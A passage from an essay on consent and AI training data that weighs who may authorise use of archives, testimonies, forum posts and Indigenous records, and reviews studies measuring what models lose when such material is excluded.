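In court, the Assembly of First Nations, which represents chiefs across Canada, supported destroying the testimonies. Walker's *Resolution calls for AFN to reverse position in IAP court case* (2026) describes a draft resolution to withdraw that support, due for a vote at the Assembly's meeting of 6 to 10 December 2026. The resolution also asks for independent reviewers to search the testimonies for information about children's deaths and burials, which would not require publishing them. Representatives can change their minds, but they can act on that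 only while the records exist. Leaving a text out of a training corpus is much milder than the Canadian order because the text survives.

### The Lacks family's seats

Canada's scheme has no provision for families to save the records of survivors who have died, according to the Yellowhead Institute's *Indian Residential School Records Project*. An American agreement did give relatives a say.

In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks without asking her, and she died later that year. Her cells, known as HeLa, kept multiplying, and laboratories all over the world still use them. In March 2013 scientists in Germany published the cells' genome without consulting her family. They had broken no rule, but they took the data down after relatives and others objected. That August the US National Institutes of Health agreed with the family that researchers would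 have to apply to see the genome. A panel of six people, two of them from the Lacks family, reviews the applications, and researchers who use the data acknowledge the family in their publications.

The relatives have a say on the panel but no veto, and the agreement did not pay them. The agreement also cannot stop a laboratory outside the Institutes' control from sequencing its own vial of cells. Still, it lets research continue while giving the family a regular part in decisions, which is more than most source communities have.

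The two arrangements are consistent because they cover different kinds of information. Lacks's genome reveals things about her children and grandchildren, so they are protecting themselves as well as her. Some residential school survivors were hiding their stories from the people who would inherit the choice. Ayâsta, the Cherokee widow, destroyed her husband's formulas for breaking up couples so that her sons would not get them. A developer that asked her descendants for permission to use such a formula would be asking the people she meant to exclude. Relatives are good representatives when the record concerns them, but poor ones when the dead person was keeping it from them. They may also have to prove who they are, as Tamara Lanier found when Harvard would not confirm her descent from Renty.

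### Whose control is community control?

Critics worry that community control means control by whoever already runs the community, and Nigeria's dispute over the Benin bronzes gives them some support. Opponents of Buhari's decree feared that the public would no longer be able to see the bronzes and that the palace would keep any money from visitors. Obiora (2025), in *Traditional Institutions and Cultural Heritage Law*, supports the Oba's claim but notes that the people of Benin mostly watched while the state government and the palace fought.

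Obiora replies that ownership under Benin's own customs came with duties. She quotes an 1898 report on West African land by T. C. Rayner, a colonial chief justice, who likened a chief to a trustee who held land for the community and could not make any important disposition of it without consulting the elders. On this account, the Oba owns the bronzes for his people and cannot do as he likes with them. But a colonial judge's view of land law is weak support for a rule about brass plaques, and trustees need someone to hold them to their duties. Returned pieces were to go on public display for the tenth anniversary of the Oba's coronation, according to *Returned Benin artefacts to go on public display* (Aliu, 2026). This is a hopeful sign, though a display at a ruler's own celebration does not give the public the regular access that a museum would.

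Supporters of community control also point out that if the Oba does not decide, museum trustees do. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to keep the current arrangement, but it doesn't help community members whom their leaders ignore.

A member who disagrees with her leaders loses less when they refuse AI training than when they refuse access. If the Eastern Band asked AI companies to leave out the formulas, a young Cherokee who thought the elders too strict could still read Mooney's book online, though she would lose a chatbot's version of it. Leaders' permission is more worrying than their refusal, because the payment goes to whichever office signs. A sensible rule would let a tribal government refuse by itself but require more for permission, including published terms, time for members to object, and the agreement of the family or society whose material it is. The government should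 not be able to refuse by itself when the material records its leaders' own conduct, since they could refuse in order to hide it. No leaders should be able to release an individual's own testimony, and the Canadian court and its critics seem to agree on this.

### Forums have owners but no elders

The people who run an online forum don't have the authority to consent for its members. Moderators remove abuse and settle quarrels, and the owner pays for the server and writes the terms of service. No member of an epilepsy forum asked them to make decisions about her medical history. A vote of current members would exclude everyone who has left or died, and on an old forum those people probably wrote most of the posts.

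But the owner, unlike a developer, can write to members at the addresses they registered with and ask for their consent. Canada's experience suggests caution here too, because a message about someone's posts on an epilepsy forum can give away their secret if it arrives in a shared inbox. The subject line should name neither the forum nor the illness. Members who agree would release only their own words, with details about sisters and colleagues removed.

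A forum could avoid much of the problem by asking new members whether outsiders may use their posts for research or AI training, and what should happen to the posts if they die or stop logging in. Their answers would not cover older posts, such as those from 2021. A forum that is about to close has a last chance to ask its members, and after that its posts survive only in other people's copies.

### Open, closed, or closed until asked

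When nobody with authority can be found, whoever holds the material still has to do something with it, and there are three plausible defaults.

| Default | Reason for it | Who loses when it is wrong | Can anyone correct the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Most people would not mind, and nobody can ask them | People who would have refused | Only in part, since copies and trained models remain |
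| Closed | Silence is not agreement | People who wanted readers, and the readers | Yes, if someone keeps the record |
| Closed until asked | Looking for the right person is worth the effort only when someone has a definite use | Requesters without money or patience, and the communities that must answer them | Usually, if each permission covers one use |

A simple calculation helps in choosing between the first two. Let *p* be the share of people in a collection who would object, *H* the harm of using one record against its subject's wishes, and *B* the benefit lost by leaving out one record whose subject would have agreed. Using everything does an average of *pH* in harm per record, and using nothing loses an average of (1 − *p*)*B* in benefit. Openness is the better default only when *p*/(1 − *p*) is smaller than *B*/*H*. If a wrongful use does twenty times as much harm as a wrongful exclusion,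 that means fewer than one person in 21 would object.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but rough guesses are often enough. For an eighteenth-century parish register, both *p* and *H* are tiny, so it should be open to AI training. For posts on a health forum, the harm *H* can be the loss of a job or a marriage, while one more account of a seizure adds little to a model. Those posts should be closed to training even if most members would have consented.

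The third default has a precedent in copyright. Since 2012 EU law has let libraries, archives and museums put "orphan works" online if a diligent search fails to find the rights holder. A rights holder who comes forward later can end the use and claim compensation. A similar rule for contested records would require whoever wants the material to do the searching and publish how they did it. A company could search carelessly, so an unanswered letter should leave the material closed. The rule suits retrieval much better than training, because nobody can undo training when the owner comes forward.

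Mooney's formulas belong under the third default, because there are known people to ask. The epilepsy post belongs under the second, at least for a long time. In the Canadian case, the Assembly of First Nations suggested that if the court insisted on keeping the testimonies, it should have them redacted and sealed for at least a hundred years. That term would outlast the woman, her sister and everyone who worked with them. It would not settle the question for the formulas, because there may still be healers to guard them.

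## What is lost when the material is left out, and who loses it?

The choice between an open and a closed default depends partly on *B*, the benefit lost when a developer leaves out a record that its subject would have been happy to share. *B* combines two losses. The model might become less able in general, which would hurt everyone who uses it. Or it might work as well as before but know less about the people whose records are missing, which would hurt mainly them. Researchers have measured the first loss several times but have hardly measured the second.

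### Training without the sites that refused

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) documents that websites began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers in mid-2023. By April 2024, the sites that had opted out accounted for 5 to 7 percent of the text in three widely used web corpora. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) puts the figure at 8 percent in January 2025, though for a different corpus, FineWeb-Edu. It also traces the blocking history of the twenty sites that had the most pages excluded, which mostly publish news, science or medical information. Some had blocked the crawler of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as early as 2021. Sites began blocking OpenAI's crawler in mid-2023 and those of other large companies within a year.

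Fan and colleagues measured the effect of these refusals by training two models of 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, one with the sites that had opted out and one without them. On ten standard tests, the model trained with those sites averaged 42.5 and the model trained without them averaged 42.8. That lead came from a single test, about what a pronoun refers to. On the other nine, the model trained with the sites was ahead by about 0.3 points. Neither gap is large enough to matter. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4 percent of the text, the average was 42.6.

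They did find a loss in medicine. They took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Adding those sites raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set of health and science claims. The gains are small, but they appear on both tests. Patients would bear this loss, including the members of an epilepsy forum.

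All this measures what is lost by obeying website operators. Someone whose case notes are in an archive has no robots.txt file, so the missing 8 percent is not the material that a consent filter would remove.

### Training on openly licensed text

A stricter rule admits only text that anyone may legally reuse. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of it from thirty sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, computer code, old books and transcripts of YouTube videos. They trained otherwise identical models of 1.7 billion weights, each on 28 billion tokens from either their own corpus or one of several others. The Common Pile model scored highest on tests of scientific and academic knowledge, but it did clearly worse than models trained on ordinary web pages on several tests of everyday common sense, such as choosing how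 a description of a familiar activity continues. Kandpal and colleagues suggest this is because their corpus has few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sports.

A model of 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens from the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. A second model, trained on two trillion tokens, did about as well as Llama 2, although the researchers had to repeat some sources up to sixteen times. Qwen3, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, was better than both on most tests. So openly licensed text trains a model about as well as the same amount of scraped text, but there is much less of it. The supply is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

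The Common Pile selects text by licence, which is a poor guide to consent. It includes books published before 1929, many of them from Project Gutenberg, so Mooney's formulas probably qualify. It also includes 40 million pages of American court decisions, whose subjects had no say in what judges wrote about them. The epilepsy post would be left out because its author never put it under an open licence. The experiment therefore supports leaving out posts like hers, though the model does somewhat worse at everyday reasoning. It can't show what a model loses without coerced records, because the corpus contains many of them.

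An even more drastic exclusion is to leave out all modern text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model called talkie, with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They trained a second model of the same design on modern web pages. Talkie did about as well as the modern model on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Dropping the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

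### Facts that few people repeat

In each of these experiments, the models kept most of their general ability but lost some specific knowledge. Fan and colleagues think removing the news publishers did so little damage because other sites republish their articles or report the same facts. Their figures support this, since filtering reduced the share of documents containing a fifty-word run from the New York Times only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent.

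That protection depends on how many people write about a subject. Thousands of pages cover an American election, so a developer can drop most of them without much effect. Swimmer's bear songs come from one book and the works that draw on it. A standard test has no questions about Cherokee healers, so a model could lose everything it had learned about them and still get the same average score. The filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues showed that removing a whole subject from the training data leaves a model ignorant of it, at least when the subject is narrow.

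Fan's team wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on New York Times articles to measure the loss from leaving out a single source. The unfiltered model answered 28.9 percent correctly and the filtered one 27.5 percent. The team describes this as a loss of specific knowledge, but the difference is fourteen questions, which chance could easily produce.

Old records may also contribute less than their length suggests. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on books transcribed by ordinary scanning software reached only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70 percent. A careful transcription of a small archive could therefore improve a model more than a much larger set of bad scans, and Cherokee people are best able to transcribe a manuscript in Sequoyah's script.

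### What a word filter threw away

The clearest case of a filter harming particular groups involved offensive language, not consent. C4 is a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl that many developers used in the early 2020s. Its builders dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally made to stop a search engine from suggesting those words as people typed. It included "sex", so the filter could remove health advice as easily as pornography.

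*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined what the pages discarded by a filter were about, whether they mentioned minorities more often than the pages that were kept, and whether their writers more often used dialects of English common among people who are not white. The filter had removed text by and about minorities at a higher rate than other text. Nobody had intended this, and the people affected had not asked for protection.

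Developers of newer corpora tend to use trained classifiers instead of word lists, but the risk remains. Kandpal and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers over much of the Common Pile, including books from the Library of Congress and other volumes published before 1929. These classifiers had been trained on online comments, and Arnett and colleagues found that an ordinary toxicity filter misclassifies old prose. In 2025, Fan's team found that obeying opt-outs had left their corpus with a smaller share of news and science and a larger share of personal blogs. They sorted the pages by topic and format but not by who had written them or whom they described, so the questions from the 2021 audit remain unanswered for opt-outs.

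A consent filter based on keywords could repeat the mistake made with C4, because words such as "plantation", "asylum" and "prisoner" are also common in the memoirs of people who escaped from such places and in their descendants' family histories. Filtering by a list of specific collections would avoid most of this problem.

### Languages with few speakers

Supporters of open training can point to speech technology as a benefit to small communities. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recogniser, on data that included 1,381 hours of Māori. Meta has built speech models for more than a thousand languages, largely from recorded readings of scripture. If both companies had waited for every community to agree, many of these languages would probably still have no speech software. Good transcription would greatly help people like the Passamaquoddy speakers who spend hours transcribing each wax cylinder.

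Those figures describe what went into the models, but speakers need to know how well the models work. A speech recogniser that gets every third word wrong can make more work for a transcriber than it saves. Scripture recordings are also limited training data, because people reading a translated gospel aloud speak slowly, formally and about a narrow range of things. A model trained on them may struggle with informal conversation. The readers had agreed to help spread a religious text, which is a different purpose from training a model. Te Hiku Media built its language tools from its own recordings, so a community does not have to give up such tools in order to be asked for consent first.

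In 2024 the linguist Linda Wiechetek and colleagues, who work on the Sámi languages of northern Europe, warned that Indigenous-language text on the web is often full of errors and that the people who feed it to models usually can't read it. Machine-written text adds more errors, and later crawlers collect it. Some books offered for sale online claim to teach Indigenous languages but contain invented words and phrases. A learner whose last fluent relative has died has no easy way to spot the mistakes and may teach them to her children.

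The builders of talkie give a similar reason for keeping mainly to English. Checking the data requires close familiarity with the documents, and they are native English speakers. They hope to add more languages. Kandpal's team dropped most text that their software did not recognise as English. Small languages are already missing from many corpora for reasons unrelated to consent, so adding a consent rule to those corpora would remove little more text in these languages.

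For a language with few speakers, bad data may be worse than none. A model trained on bad Cherokee may produce fluent nonsense, whereas a learner will probably notice when a model that has seen no Cherokee fails. So leaving text out is a loss only if the text is good, and it takes speakers to judge that.

### What a model learns from the colonisers

A model trained without the records that incriminate colonial officials would depend on what later historians wrote about those records. That may be enough for a famous massacre, because so many people have retold it. But the only account of a particular plantation or mission school may be an inventory or punishment book that perhaps no historian has read. A model trained without Mooney's book, or anything that quotes it, would describe him as a scholar who preserved Cherokee medicine, without mentioning that he threatened Swimmer's pay.

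Models also learn the writers' opinions from the same records. Models trained only on historical text show this most clearly, because they have learned nothing modern to offset those opinions. Historians have good reasons to want such models. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth hope to use their model, Ranke-4B, to study how people reasoned before they knew how events would turn out, since no instruction can make a modern model forget the Second World War. They also report a warning from a fellow researcher, Ahmad, that such models depend on which archives survived and which were digitised, and so risk reproducing colonial hierarchies.

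Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, more than a third of them parliamentary or legal. Masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones in this corpus by five to one. When they mapped how the model relates fifty words about civilisation and empire, "progress" fell next to "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary". In a modern model it fell next to "improvement" and "machine". The map is suggestive at best, because the method reduces many dimensions to two and can exaggerate clusters, and the two models also differ in design. Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue that developers should preserve such associations, because a model without imperial thinking would be useless for studying it. That is a good argument for a research tool, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot that helps children with homework.

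*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) measured how often this kind of prejudice comes out unprompted in small models trained on Polish print from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", one model produced the stock antisemitic figure of the corrupting tavern-keeper, and a larger one invented population statistics that contradicted each other. The developer then gave the larger model 2,577 neutral openings that named no group. About 12 percent of the continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. The developer read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. That suggests a rate of about one in a hundred for neutral prompts, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Five current language models, asked to judge a similar set, found prejudice in anywhere from 6 to 40 percent of it. The paper recommends against using these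 models publicly without a filter and a visible explanation. It marks consent as "not applicable" because the material is printed matter from 1800 to 1918.

However, people can learn from seeing old opinions plainly. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Britain and the United States talked to either talkie or a modern model, GPT-5.5, then predicted how it would judge situations such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support her. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among the others. Most people think morals have declined, and a conversation of about twenty minutes may have weakened that belief more than an hour's reading would. The study does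 not establish what people in 1930 thought, because the researchers chose the situations and picked one answer from the model for each. They also did not ask about empire. But the results give some support to those who want to keep offensive records and explain them.

### Who speaks in a historical corpus

A historical corpus is unequal even before anyone applies a consent rule. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 7 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 percent of the tokens came from books in Harvard's library, skewed towards American publications. British sources made up most of the rest. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus leaves out records from the rest of the English-speaking world.

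The corpus does include transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, where clerks took down the speech of servants, sailors and thieves who would never have written a book. The transcripts contain 39 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the total. The defendants were in court under compulsion, so a strict rule against coerced records would remove the transcripts and keep Harvard's books. Removing them from a corpus like this one would quite literally silence these people a second time, and no test of general ability would detect the loss.

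Cleaning can also destroy information about where a text came from. Luo's team deleted ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' notes because modern libraries had added them and the model was not supposed to know anything after 1913. Their reason was sound, but a developer who wanted to record each book's history would need that information.

Adding more people's writing to the training data may not be enough for a model to represent their perspectives. *Chronologic* (2026) tests whether a model can answer as a particular kind of writer would have, such as "an Indian historian in the 1920s". It warns that models trained on the past may still struggle to speak from any specific point of view. A model could train on thousands of pages by colonised writers and still answer in a voice averaged across all its sources.

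### Measuring the losses

The evidence is strong for some of these losses and missing for others.

| Possible loss | Who would bear it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Every user | Measured for website opt-outs and open licences, in small models; close to zero |
| Everyday common sense | Every user | Measured; a clear drop without ordinary web writing |
| Medical knowledge | Patients and their families | Measured; a small drop when medical sites opt out |
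| Knowledge of peoples whom few others describe | Those peoples, and anyone who asks about them | Assumed; filtering experiments make it likely |
| Useful tools for small languages | Speakers and learners | Assumed, and doubtful where the text is poor |
| Evidence of past wrongs | Descendants, historians | Assumed; it depends on how many later accounts exist |

Testing the assumed losses would require at least four models. One would be trained with the coerced records and one without them. A third would be trained with the records but without an equal amount of other text, chosen at random, to show whether any difference comes from the records or just from having less data. For a fourth, developers would replace the records with work that people from the same communities had agreed to provide. If the fourth model did as well on questions about Cherokee medicine as the first, developers would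 have little reason to use Mooney's formulas.

Each version needs to be trained several times because scores vary by chance. The Polish models were trained only once each, and scores on Fan's pronoun test differed by five points between two nearly identical models. The first experiments need not be expensive. Grigorian and Yaghoobian trained their model in about 118 hours on one rented machine. A historical corpus is a good place to start because coerced records probably make up a larger share of it than of the modern web.

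The people concerned should write the questions, because they know what a good answer would contain and which subjects to avoid. Eastern Band members could write questions about Cherokee history, and Old Bailey historians could write them about the London poor. About 400 questions would reliably show a difference of ten percentage points between the models. A one-point difference would take about 40,000, which is too many to ask of elders. For languages, fluent speakers could grade the models' sentences without knowing which model wrote them.

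Researchers could also use the same models to test what exclusion achieves. They could ask each one for the kind of charm that Ayâsta tore out of her husband's book, and Cherokee readers could judge whether the answer revealed anything real. If the model trained without Mooney's text revealed as much as the others, leaving out his book would have removed knowledge without protecting the secret.
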